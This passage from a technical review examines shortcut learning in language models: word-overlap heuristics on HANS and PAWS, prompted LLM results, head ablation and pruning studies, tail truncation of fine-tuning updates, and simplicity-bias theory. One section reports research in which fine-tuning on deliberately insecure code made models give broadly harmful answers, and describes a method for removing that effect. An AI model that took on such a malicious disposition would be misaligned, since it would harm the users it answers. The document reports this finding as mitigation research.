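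This fits the HANS results rather well. Minority examples make up between 0.07% and 0.19% of MNLI, depending on how they are counted. BERT's pretraining text had about 3.3 billion words, which puts it between the last two rows of the table. At that share of counterexamples, we might expect BERT to use the shortcut inconsistently and RoBERTa not to use it. However, the match may be partly luck. The artificial tasks have simple rules and no labelling errors, and Warstadt and colleagues expect natural language inference to need more data because it combines grammar with knowledge of the world.

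They also allowed smaller networks for the smaller amounts of text, so network size may explain some of the trend. They report that longer fine-tuning was no more effective in pilot runs, and they settled on five epochs. That is unsurprising for tasks with no counterexamples, where additional epochs provide no evidence against the rule a model has already learned.

### Prompted large models on HANS and PAWS

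Today's large models can do these tasks from a prompt, without fine-tuning. Scores from prompting show whether a model is susceptible to word overlap, but they can't show the effect of longer fine-tuning.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues tested ten such models on HANS in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024). The table gives the results for the lexical overlap part, from prompts with no worked examples. HEUR and balanced accuracy are calculated from the two published accuracies.

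| Model | Consistent | Inconsistent | HEUR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7% | 100.0% | −3.3 | 98.4% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 94.3% | 96.8% | −2.5 | 95.6% |
| Gemini-Pro | 81.3% | 97.7% | −16.4 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 84.3% | 89.2% | −4.9 | 86.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.5% | 83.8% | −14.3 | 76.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 53.9% | 96.2% | −42.3 | 75.1% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 99.0% | 42.2% | 56.8 | 70.6% |
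| LLaMA2-7B | 76.9% | 40.0% | 36.9 | 58.5% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 66.9% | 40.7% | 26.2 | 53.8% |

GPT-4 does slightly better than RoBERTa-large after six epochs of fine-tuning (96.0%). Mistral-7B's strongly negative HEUR probably reflects a general preference for "neutral", which the model also shows on ordinary MNLI pairs.

Word overlap is the easiest of the three HANS heuristics for most of these models. GPT-4 was right on only 73.5% of inconsistent subsequence pairs and 80.0% of inconsistent constituent pairs, and LLaMA3-70B on 39.9% and 11.1%. One subsequence pair has the premise that the manager near the professor recommended the bankers and the hypothesis that the professor recommended them. Gemini-Pro accepted the hypothesis and said that it restates the premise.

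Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, the opposite of what Bandel and colleagues found, but the evidence is mixed. Among the LLaMA2 models, the middle-sized one has the best balanced accuracy on lexical overlap and the largest has the worst. The larger LLaMA3 model is better on lexical overlap but worse on the constituent pairs. Unlike BERT and RoBERTa, these models were also trained to follow instructions, and that training may affect their answers as much as size does.

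Putting three MNLI examples in the prompt made some models use the shortcut again. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on inconsistent pairs fell from 83.8% to 38.7%, while its accuracy on consistent pairs rose from 69.5% to 93.3%. LLaMA2-70B ended at 3.6% on inconsistent pairs and 100% on consistent ones. Neither model got worse on ordinary MNLI pairs, so they had not started to answer "entailment" every time. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed. Utama and colleagues saw a similar drop on inconsistent pairs when they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on small samples of MNLI, whereas prompting leaves the weights unchanged. When the prompt examples came from HANS instead, GPT-3.5-Turbo got 90.3% of the inconsistent pairs right.

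Asking a model to reason step by step before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting) helped where the shortcut was strongest. LLaMA2-70B rose from 40.7% to 69.7% on inconsistent pairs and also improved on consistent ones. GPT-4 did not improve on inconsistent pairs and lost almost 3 points on consistent ones.

PAWS remained hard. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 74.3% and GPT-4 64.2%, compared with 81.2% and 73.7% on ordinary Quora pairs. Gemini-Pro scored 47.4%, and the other five models scored between 49.5% and 52.0%. So many scores near 50% suggest that the sample had equal numbers of paraphrases and non-paraphrases, unlike the usual PAWS test set, so we can't compare these figures directly with those for fine-tuned models.

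In 2025, Min and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-4o, which scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on all of HANS. GPT-4's accuracies on the six parts of HANS in the 2024 study average about 90%, so the newer model did worse, although the prompts and samples differed. When the prompt also included a graph of each sentence's meaning, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 87% on HANS but fell to 75% on MNLI. Min and colleagues attribute the gain on HANS to the graphs exaggerating small differences between sentences, which makes the model reject entailment more often.

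Both GPT models are old by the standards of late 2026. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) runs a related test on some later models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each of its 160 syllogisms has two premises and a conclusion, which may or may not follow from them and may or may not be believable. Six of the 14 models judged over 95% of the arguments correctly, while Llama 3.2 1B got 51.9%, about what guessing would give. The conclusion of a syllogism reuses terms from the premises whether or not it follows, so a model could not score over 95% by counting shared words. However, the study was designed to separate logic from believability, and its arguments have a much more regular form than PAWS sentences.

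### Have the models already seen the tests?

HANS and PAWS have been online since 2019. A model whose pretraining text includes the test pairs and their labels could answer from memory, which researchers call contamination. BERT and RoBERTa are much less exposed to this because their pretraining text is mostly older than these test sets. Yuan and colleagues do not report checking for contamination.

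The pattern of scores is some evidence against plain memorisation. The three parts of HANS come in one dataset, so a model that had memorised the labels should do well on all three. LLaMA3-70B gets 96.8% of the inconsistent lexical overlap pairs right but only 11.1% of the inconsistent constituent pairs. The model could still have seen the best-known examples, such as passives and swapped subjects and objects, in the many papers that discuss them.

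Developers may also include inference and paraphrase data when they train a model to follow instructions, and this second kind of contamination is harder to detect. Outsiders can't tell whether a prompted model has had many passes through MNLI or none. Yuan and colleagues suggest that overfitting to inference and paraphrase tasks could explain why some models favour one label even on balanced data.

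HANS pairs are fairly simple to replace, because a program can generate new ones from new templates. PAWS pairs need human judges, so replacing them costs more.

### Fine-tuning in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on shortcuts still uses BERT as a baseline, and its results have hardly changed. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT with ordinary fine-tuning scores 52.4% on HANS. On the inconsistent lexical overlap pairs it averages 9.5%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points over three seeds. The best special training method that kept accuracy on entailments high raised the HANS score to 65.0%. Bhargava and colleagues got a higher score, 69%, from BERT-base with four epochs of ordinary training in their own program. The choice of baseline can therefore determine whether a new method looks like an improvement, and Bandel and colleagues recommend comparing new methods with large, sufficiently trained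 models.

Larger models still pick up misleading cues in fine-tuning. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B to choose among five diagnoses for a described patient. Some descriptions included an early suggestion, and 70% of these suggestions were correct in the training data. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model was right on 65.8% of test cases without a suggestion but only 37.0% of those with a misleading one. Counterexamples were far more common in this training data than in MNLI, yet misleading suggestions still lowered accuracy by about 29 points. The results don't include the model before fine-tuning, which might also have followed the suggestion.

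In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues gave the model 200 sums whose answer equalled both the first number plus 2 and the second number minus 2. On test sums where the two rules gave different answers, the model followed the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%. The training data fit both rules equally well, so more epochs could not teach the model which one its trainers meant. Gao and colleagues instead stated the rule in words, adding a loss for examples paired with the right rule and subtracting one for examples paired with the wrong rule. The model then followed the intended rule at least 96% of the time, even when the test prompt left it out. On the misleading diagnoses, the same method reached only 45.2%.

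In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) tried to remove such cues from finished models. They used ten examples to find the neurons in one layer that contributed most to confident answers, then switched those neurons off. LLaMA2-7B gained 7.6 points on BoolQ but only 0.67 on natural language inference. They didn't separate examples by word overlap, so the small gain doesn't show whether the model relied on overlap.

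Fine-tuning can also teach a model incidental features that affect its behaviour far outside the task. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, studied three cases:

- A coding model with 32 billion weights learned to write insecure code, and then gave harmful answers to general questions.
- A chat model with 1.5 billion weights learned from bad medical advice, with a similar effect.
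- A model trained on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit users shifted to the right on unrelated political topics.

They explain this as a shortcut that comes from how people collected the data. A model wrote the examples of insecure code under instructions to hide the flaws, as a malicious programmer would. Every example therefore teaches both the task and the malicious character, and the two can't be separated within the training data. In an earlier experiment they cite, training on the same kind of code with an educational purpose did not produce harmful answers elsewhere.

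They fine-tune the model once and find the dominant direction in the weight changes. They assume that this direction represents the incidental feature, because every example pushes the weights the same way along it while the task pushes them in many directions. They then fine-tune the original model again, removing the part of each update that lies along that direction. In the first case, this removed all the harmful answers, and the model did 98% as well on the coding task as one fine-tuned normally. In the second case, it reduced harmful answers about fivefold, and in the third it cut the political shift by more than half.

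Word overlap in MNLI differs from these cases because hundreds of training pairs contradict the heuristic, and a model can learn from those pairs during additional epochs. Researchers could test whether additional epochs help a current model as they helped RoBERTa-base by fine-tuning one on MNLI and evaluating it on newly written pairs after one and six epochs, scoring each label separately. They would also need its score before fine-tuning, since a model that starts near GPT-4's level on lexical overlap has almost no room to improve there.

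## What changes inside the network during longer training

A model may stop making the errors that word overlap causes because the shortcut is gone, or because something else in the network now corrects it. Test scores alone are not enough to tell which has happened. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen investigated the question in *The Heuristic Core* by removing parts of fine-tuned models and testing what remained.

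### Attention heads, ablation and pruning

BERT-base represents each word as a list of numbers and updates these lists in 12 successive layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information between words, and a feed-forward layer, which works on each word separately. The whole network has 144 heads.

For each word i, a head computes a score s(i, j) for every word j in the two texts. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

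weight(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σ exp(s(i, k)),

where the sum covers every word k. The head then adds information from the other words to word i in proportion to these weights. Suppose the premise is "The doctor advised the president" and the hypothesis is "The president advised the doctor". A head that links the second "doctor" mainly to the first has found a repeated word.

Ablation means removing a component to see what it contributes. Bhaskar and colleagues replace the component's output with its average over the training data. The later layers still receive numbers in the usual range, but those numbers no longer depend on the current pair.

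Pruning removes many components at once. In this study, every head and feed-forward layer can be switched on or off, and the model's weights stay fixed. A program searches for the settings that keep the predictions closest to the full model's while removing a chosen share of the components, called the sparsity. The remaining components form a subnetwork. The search is partly random, so different seeds give different subnetworks of the same model. The program never removed a feed-forward layer, so the subnetworks differ only in their heads.

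### Twelve subnetworks of one model

Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI for five epochs, reaching 83.3% accuracy on ordinary examples. They focused on the four inconsistent HANS templates on which this model was most accurate. It classified 86.7% of pairs with swapped subject and object correctly, while the best of the 100 three-epoch runs by McCoy, Min and Linzen scored 66%. The model is therefore useful for studying how BERT overcomes the shortcut, though it isn't typical.

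They pruned it with 12 seeds. At 50% sparsity, every subnetwork stayed within 3 points of the full model on MNLI, but the results on HANS varied widely. One subnetwork scored 41.4% on swapped pairs and 18.0% on pairs like "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The actor ran". Another scored 19.5% on swapped pairs and 50.2% on the other type.

The 50.2% is better than the full model's 33.0%, but it may not reflect better understanding. The "if" pairs test the constituent heuristic. Juneja and colleagues found that, among the 100 BERT runs, models that avoided this heuristic tended to do worse on MNLI. They suspect these models had failed to learn grammar. Scores on the lexical overlap templates are easier to interpret, because models that scored higher on them also tended to do better on MNLI.

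At 70% sparsity, MNLI accuracy was 74% to 76%, and nearly all the subnetworks failed on almost every inconsistent template. They did slightly better than the full model on templates where the shortcut works, so they were following the shortcut rather than making random errors. A model trained on Quora showed the same pattern at sparsities of 30% and 60%.

### Competing subnetworks or a shared core

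A model could come to contain such different subnetworks in two ways. Training may produce a shortcut and a better solution separately, which then compete until the better one takes over. Researchers have given this explanation for grokking, in which a small network first memorizes its training data and generalizes only much later. Alternatively, the model may learn simple features first and then add attention heads that build on them.

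| | Separate subnetworks compete | Later heads build on earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in shortcut and better subnetworks | Mostly different | Partly shared |
| Effective size as the model generalizes | Falls | Rises |

Effective size is the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy on a given test is within 3 points of the full model's. It should fall if a compact solution replaces a larger one, as in the explanation of grokking.

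Bhaskar and colleagues found nine heads that appear in all 24 MNLI subnetworks, 12 at each of two sparsity levels. If 12 subnetworks each kept a random 30% of the 144 heads, the expected number of heads shared by all 12 would be 144 × 0.3¹², or less than 0.0001. The nine heads also appeared when the researchers pruned the checkpoint from just before accuracy on HANS began to rise.

The overlap is less remarkable than a comparison with chance suggests, because each search looks for a subnetwork that reproduces the same model's predictions, and any head that matters for those predictions is likely to turn up every time. The shortcut subnetworks and the partly successful ones do overlap, but this kind of search could have missed a separate solution.

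To measure effective size during training, Bhaskar and colleagues pruned successive checkpoints to sparsity levels 5% apart, with three seeds each. The effective size stayed about the same for MNLI, but for HANS it rose steeply as accuracy rose, which matches the second account.

Part of this rise follows from the definition. Before the model generalizes, it gets almost all the inconsistent pairs wrong, and any small subnetwork that follows the shortcut can match that. The rise is evidence against a switch to a smaller solution, but a switch to a separate, larger one would also produce it. Removing the shared heads is a better test, since a separate solution should work without them.

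### Removing the shared heads

The table shows accuracy after removing each of the nine heads from the full MNLI model. The three HANS columns cover inconsistent pairs with swapped subject and object, with a prepositional phrase, and with "if". Head numbers start at 0.

| Removed | MNLI | Swapped | Prepositional phrase | "If" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3% | 86.7% | 73.5% | 33.0% |
| One head outside the nine (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% | 73.1% | 33.5% |
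| Layer 2, head 3 | 83.2% | 79.3% | 72.3% | 28.8% |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4% | 70.3% | 58.6% | 28.5% |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5% | 68.6% | 60.2% | 28.2% |
| Layer 3, head 11 | 83.5% | 81.8% | 70.1% | 31.0% |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 41.8% | 21.2% |
| Layer 8, head 2 | 83.7% | 84.5% | 69.5% | 31.6% |
| Layer 8, head 11 | 81.0% | 88.3% | 76.5% | 37.6% |
| Layer 9, head 9 | 83.4% | 87.7% | 74.2% | 36.1% |
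| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 72.2% | 41.1% |
| Layer 2 head 5, layer 3 head 7 and layer 4 head 0 | 80.4% | 3.6% | 11.1% | 20.1% |

Removing the head in layer 4 almost halves accuracy on swapped pairs but lowers MNLI accuracy by only 0.4 points. Removing three heads reduces accuracy on swapped pairs to 3.6%, about what a model that always follows the shortcut would score. MNLI accuracy is still 80.4%, so the model is not just answering "entailment" to everything.

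Four of the nine heads attend mainly to words that occur in both premise and hypothesis. The others attend to the previous word, the next word or the marker that separates the two sentences. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the nine heads compute simple features that later heads depend on. This makes sense for swapped pairs, because a model has to match each word with its counterpart in the other sentence to detect that the doctor and the president have changed roles. Finding repeated words is a first step in that matching.

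They also describe the effect of removing the three heads as superadditive, meaning larger than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. That is true of the two lexical overlap templates. On swapped pairs, the separate losses add up to about 76 points and the combined loss is 83. On the "if" pairs, however, the separate losses add up to about 21 points and the combined loss is 13.

The result also suggests that "heuristic core", Bhaskar and colleagues' name for the nine heads, is imperfect. Without the three removed heads, the model answers "entailment" more often on swapped pairs, for over 96% of them. If the shortcut depended on those heads to detect overlap, removing them should make that answer less frequent. Other parts of the network must therefore carry enough information about overlap for the shortcut to work. Two heads in later layers fit the name better, because removing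 either of them raises accuracy on the "if" pairs, by 5 and 8 points, though each removal also lowers accuracy on MNLI by about 2 points.

Five of the Quora model's eight shared heads are also among the nine in the MNLI model. Removing layer 4, head 0 lowers the Quora model's accuracy on the non-paraphrases in PAWS from 14.8% to 3.3%. Because the two tasks have different training data, Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some of these heads may already detect repeated words in BERT before fine-tuning, but they didn't test this.

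The 14.8% came after the Quora model had trained for 40,000 updates with batches of 256, or about 28 passes through the training set. The model still accepted most non-paraphrases as paraphrases, which supports the earlier evidence that repeating the Quora data does little to improve performance on PAWS.

### RoBERTa and GPT-2

RoBERTa-base also has heads that appear in every subnetwork (11 of them), and its effective size also rises as it generalizes. But removing one head lowers its accuracy less, by at most about 10 points on swapped pairs, from 99.4% to 89.8%. At 50% sparsity, RoBERTa's subnetworks still averaged 67.4% on these pairs, so RoBERTa may have several ways of detecting the swap.

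GPT-2, a model that reads text from left to right, fits the account less well. After ten epochs on MNLI, the small version got more than 30% right on only one inconsistent HANS template, the "if" pairs, where it scored 47.4%. Subnetworks averaged 33.9% on these pairs at 60% sparsity and 26.9% at 40%. The sparser ones did worse on entailments, with average accuracy on one consistent template falling from 98.1% to 85.3%.

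Late in training, the full GPT-2 model also got slightly worse on some consistent templates. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that it had learned surface rules for both accepting and rejecting entailment. If so, some of its success on the "if" pairs came from a second shortcut, and a falling HEUR score would again make the model seem to have learned more than it had.

All three models are small by current standards, and both tasks are classification. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that models with 7 billion weights or more may learn to generalize differently.

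### What "abandon" means

After longer training, BERT keeps the heads that match repeated words and needs them to reject swapped pairs, but the later parts of the network use the information differently. Bandel and colleagues write that longer training leads models to abandon the shortcut. That can be a fair description of a model's answers, but the ablations suggest that it is misleading about the network.

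This fits the stitching experiments of Brown and colleagues, who compared BERT models that did well on HANS with ones that did badly. The models' lower layers were interchangeable, and they differed only in the layers near the output. The heads whose removal does the most damage are in layers 2 to 4, which are among the interchangeable layers.

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) measured information about overlap more directly in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from BERT's final representation of a pair whether every hypothesis word occurs in the premise. Half the pairs had this property, so recording each answer takes one bit without the representation. The compression score is the number of bits needed without the representation divided by the number needed with it. A higher score means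 the information is easier to extract.

| BERT-base model | Compression | Probe accuracy | Inconsistent lexical overlap pairs in HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | 77.4% | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Eight debiasing methods | 3.6 to 4.9 | 90.9% to 93.6% | 53.2% to 75.3% |

Fine-tuning made overlap easier to extract from the model's representations, and debiasing methods, which reduce reliance on the shortcut, made it easier still. A model can therefore make fewer overlap errors while representing overlap more clearly. However, the two were only weakly correlated across the eight debiased models (0.36). When Mendelson and Belinkov repeated the experiment on SNLI, two methods improved HANS accuracy but made overlap harder to extract.

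A probe can show that information is present in a model but not that the model uses it. Mendelson and Belinkov also didn't vary the length of training. The probes therefore support the general point that overlap information can remain in a model that doesn't rely on the shortcut, but they don't show what happens between one epoch and six.

### Removing individual weights

In *A Win-win Deal*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022) pruned individual weights instead of whole heads. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and then removed up to 70% of the 84 million weights in its layers. The subnetworks kept at least 95% of the full model's ordinary accuracy and did slightly better on HANS, whereas Bhaskar and colleagues found that removing more heads lowered HANS accuracy.

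Liu and colleagues also used HANS training data to choose which weights to keep. The resulting subnetworks of the fine-tuned model scored nearly 100% on the HANS test pairs, with 20% to 70% of the weights removed. These subnetworks initially appear to be the separate solution that pruning whole heads did not reveal.

But setting 84 million switches is itself a powerful form of training. Liu and colleagues used the same method on a BERT model that had never been fine-tuned and found subnetworks about as good at MNLI as a fully fine-tuned model. When they used HANS training data, subnetworks of the pretrained model also scored very high on HANS. Setting the switches can evidently train a network to do a task it could not do before. As with any model trained on HANS, the near-perfect score may only show that the subnetwork learned the dataset's templates. Bhaskar and colleagues pruned whole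 attention heads partly because finer pruning can produce behaviour that the original model doesn't have.

### Shortcuts in other parts of a network

Removing attention heads can reduce some shortcuts. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In about 0.3% of the training reviews, they inserted an actor's name that always appeared with the same label. Inserting the name linked to the negative label into positive test reviews lowered accuracy on them from 84.1% to 54.3%.

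To find the components responsible for the shortcut, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on a review with a neutral name and on the same review with the shortcut name, then copied the output of single components from one run into the other. Copying the output of a few attention heads in the last two layers changed the prediction most. The name's effect starts in the first feed-forward layer, which retrieves features associated with the actor, and the late heads use these features to push the prediction toward one label. This route reproduced 57% of the accuracy lost on positive reviews. They report that switching off the late heads greatly reduced the effect of the names and did little harm to the rest of the task.

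The difference from BERT is probably due to how useful each cue is for the task. An actor's name is almost irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so a model loses little by ignoring it. But a model that compares two sentences needs to represent which words they share, even if it doesn't base its prediction on that alone.

Shortcuts also aren't always confined to a few components. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) studied image classifiers with misleading cues such as a watermark. They divided each network into six blocks and trained some blocks on images with the cue and others on clean images. No single block accounted for the whole loss of accuracy. Blocks before the last did most of the encoding of the cue, while the last block accounted for 67% to 88% of the loss of useful features in their main comparison. This resembles the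 division in BERT between lower layers that detect overlap and later layers that determine how it affects the prediction, but image and language models may differ.

### Cutting the tail of the fine-tuning update

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, looked at what fine-tuning changes instead of at the finished network. They subtract each weight matrix of the original model from its fine-tuned version, which gives the update ΔW. A standard method, singular value decomposition, writes the update as a sum of simple parts:

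ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

Each part measures how much of one direction, v, is in the layer's input and adds a proportional amount of a direction u to its output. The singular value σ sets the strength of this effect, and the parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. Sun and Troitskii keep the strongest parts, drop the rest (the tail), and add the shortened update back to the original weights without further training. For an update with 1,000 parts, keeping 10% means keeping the first 100.

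They fine-tuned three instruction-following models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on four datasets, including MNLI and Quora. They then measured the gap in accuracy between examples where the shortcut works and examples where it fails. Keeping 5% to 20% of the parts reduced this gap in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, at a cost of less than 2 points of overall accuracy. The reduction ranged from 23%, for a model trained on MNLI, to 68%, for one trained to detect toxic comments. (Their abstract claims a reduction of up to five times, but 68% is only about threefold.)

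Keeping the weakest parts of the update or a random selection worked less well than keeping the strongest. However, the weaker parts still make up a non-negligible share of the update. In the layers examined, the strongest 73% to 78% of the parts accounted for 90% of its total squared size.

The main uncertainty is whether the tail has a special role, because dropping most of the update also moves the model back towards its original state. Many instruction-following models can already do these tasks without fine-tuning, so a partial return to that state could reduce the shortcut by itself. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects on MNLI and Quora. Shrinking the whole update evenly until accuracy falls by the same amount would be a useful comparison.

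This result and the ablations could both be right, even though removal reduces the shortcut in one study and restores it in the other, because the two methods remove different things. Ablating a head discards what it learned in both pretraining and fine-tuning, while truncation leaves the pretrained weights in place. If heads already match repeated words before fine-tuning, truncation would preserve those heads but could still weaken the connection from overlap to "entailment".

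They are harder to reconcile on what fine-tuning learns early and what it learns late. Sun and Troitskii suggest that broad task patterns produce the strongest parts of the update, while weaker, less consistent regularities such as shortcuts end up in the tail. But word overlap in MNLI is not a weak regularity, and BERT learns it early. It later learns from a few hundred minority examples when overlap is misleading, and this knowledge seems more likely to end up in the tail. If so, truncating the tail should make the shortcut stronger.

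Sun and Troitskii tested larger, differently trained models on ordinary examples instead of HANS or PAWS, so their results don't settle the question for BERT. Researchers could find out whether the tail of BERT's updates contains the shortcut or the correction to it by truncating the updates of an early and a late checkpoint, then scoring consistent and inconsistent HANS pairs separately.

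## Theory and small models: why the shortcut comes first and whether it is unlearned

Nobody can derive mathematically what a network the size of BERT will learn, so researchers study much smaller networks on artificial data, where they know exactly which feature is the shortcut and how often it fails. Their results mostly agree on why networks learn the shortcut first. They differ on whether further training overcomes it, largely because only some of the datasets contain exceptions to the shortcut.

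### A two-feature example

The following example is an illustration and doesn't describe any real network. A program answers yes/no questions using two features. The meaning feature points to the correct answer on every training example, and the shortcut feature does so on 99% of them. The program has a weight for each, m for meaning and s for the shortcut. The score of the correct answer is m + s when the features agree and m − s when they disagree, and its probability is 1/(1 + exp(−score)). The average loss is

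L(m, s) = 0.99 log(1 + exp(−(m + s))) + 0.01 log(1 + exp(−(m − s))).

Suppose the program hasn't learned the meaning feature yet, so m = 0. The 99% of examples that fit the shortcut push s up and the 1% that contradict it push s down. The two effects balance when

0.99/(1 + exp(s)) = 0.01/(1 + exp(−s)),

which gives exp(s) = 99 and s = ln 99, or about 4.6. The program then gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 99%, which is how often that answer is right. Its accuracy is 99% overall and 0% on the minority examples.

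The table shows the value of s that minimises the loss as m grows, with the probability of the correct answer on each kind of example.

| m | Best s | Shortcut is right | Shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.60 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 3.65 | 99.1% | 6.6% |
| 2 | 2.92 | 99.3% | 28.4% |
| 3 | 2.54 | 99.6% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 2.33 | 99.9% | 93.5% |
| No limit | 2.30 | 100% | 100% |

Once m exceeds s, at about 2.64, the program's accuracy on the minority examples jumps from 0% to 100%, while its overall accuracy rises by one percentage point.

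The shortcut weight never returns to zero. When m is large, log(1 + exp(−x)) is almost equal to exp(−x), so the loss is approximately

exp(−m) × [0.99 exp(−s) + 0.01 exp(s)].

The loss is smallest when exp(2s) = 99, so s tends to half of ln 99, about 2.3. At this strength, the loss is about five times smaller than it would be without the shortcut, because the shortcut still raises the program's confidence on 99% of the examples. With more training, the meaning feature comes to outweigh the shortcut, but s stays near 2.3. The change is slow because m grows only with the logarithm of training time.

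The weight remaining on the shortcut can matter on a test set like HANS. Suppose m is 5 and s is 2.33, so the program gets every training example right. If the meaning feature is only 40% as strong in an unfamiliar kind of sentence, it contributes 2.0 to the score, which is less than the shortcut's 2.33, so the shortcut again determines the answer.

### When the meaning feature is hard to learn

In this example, the shortcut comes first only if the meaning feature is harder to learn. If both weights start at zero and learn equally fast, the meaning weight m is ahead from the first update, because every example raises m while some lower the shortcut weight s. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) make this point with essentially the same two-feature task in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They ask why real classifiers rely on shortcuts even when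 a simple, fully reliable feature is available.

Suppose meaning is harder to learn than the shortcut, so that m moves only a hundredth as far as s in response to the same gradient. (The gradient measures how quickly the loss changes with a weight, and training moves each weight in proportion to it.) The gradient on m has a size of 0.5 at the start and falls to 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198, about 4% of its starting size, once s has reached 4.6. Half of the remaining gradient comes from the 1% of examples that contradict the shortcut. The weight m therefore keeps growing, but it takes roughly ten times as long to reach 2.64 as it would without the shortcut feature. For most of that time, overall accuracy stays at 99%.

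This resembles the curves of Tu and colleagues, in which accuracy on HANS kept rising for several epochs after ordinary accuracy had levelled off. It also suggests one way pretraining could help. If a pretrained model already represents who did what to whom, the meaning weight can grow faster, and the shortcut dominates for less time.

Memorisation can prevent the recovery. Suppose the program has one additional weight for each training example, active only on that example, and 100 of the 10,000 examples are exceptions to the shortcut. When s is 4.6, the gradient on the additional weight of an exception is about 0.0001. The gradient on m is 0.0198, but m moves only a hundredth as far for the same gradient, so its effective speed is about 0.0002. The program therefore memorises each exception about half as fast as it learns the meaning feature. With 1,000 examples and the same share of exceptions,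 it would memorise each one about five times as fast as it learns the meaning feature.

Once the program has memorised the exceptions, they no longer do much to raise m or keep s low. The program gets every training example right but may still follow the shortcut on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues saw something similar in their group-robustness experiments, where BERT fitted the exceptions in its training set without improving on new exceptions.

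Nagarajan and colleagues found that a linear classifier can fail in this way too. They separated handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9, using enough features of each image for a linear rule to classify the training set perfectly. They then added one number, representing a background colour, that agreed with the label more often than not, and reversed this relationship at test time. Test accuracy was lower when colour and label had agreed more closely in training. They tested the classifier that gradient descent approaches after unlimited training, so more epochs would not have helped. They explain the failure partly by showing that small weights on the image features are enough to fit the few images whose colour disagrees with the label, so the classifier can keep using colour for the rest.

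### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple rules even when more complex ones are available. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two answers as well as that feature alone allows. If all positive examples have a value above zero and all negative ones a value below it, one piece is enough. If the two answers alternate in five bands along the scale, the boundary needs four pieces.

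In one experiment, networks were trained on data with one simple feature and many complex (five-band) features, any one of which was enough to determine the answer. To test whether the networks relied on a feature, the experimenters scrambled it by replacing its values with those from randomly chosen examples. When the simple feature was scrambled, the networks did no better than guessing. Scrambling all the complex features didn't change the networks' answers, even when there were 249 of them. When the simple feature was removed from the training data, networks learned the complex features and reached 100% accuracy.

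Image classifiers behaved the same way. In one experiment, each image had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard networks relied only on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

Shah and colleagues also prove a theorem for a network with one hidden layer and three kinds of input: a simple feature, a three-band feature and random noise. When there are many inputs and enough examples, the network soon classifies almost everything correctly, while its weights on the three-band feature stay close to their small starting values. The theorem covers only a fixed, small number of updates, so it explains why the network learns the simple feature first but doesn't show that this feature stays dominant. Unlike MNLI, the training data contain no exceptions to the simple rule.

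Another of their experiments is closer to fine-tuning, because the simple feature determined the answer for only 90% of examples and was uninformative for the rest. A network using it alone could reach 95% accuracy. The other features had seven bands and always determined the answer. The networks still relied only on the simple feature, even after a search over learning rates and other settings. They scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data, but between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training data. Since they didn't use the seven-band features, they must have memorised most of the training examples for which the simple feature didn't determine the answer.

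These results show how strong the bias can be, but they depend on artificial features whose complexity researchers can count. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because the field had no general definition of a feature. They define features rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much simpler word overlap is than sentence meaning.

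### Gradient starvation

In the two-feature example, learning the shortcut shrank the gradient on the meaning weight from 0.5 to 0.0198. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this kind of effect, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give a more general definition. Let a₁ be the strength of one feature in the training data and z₂ the fully trained network's response to another. The first feature starves the second if

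dz₂ / d(a₁²) < 0,

that is, if making the first feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the second.

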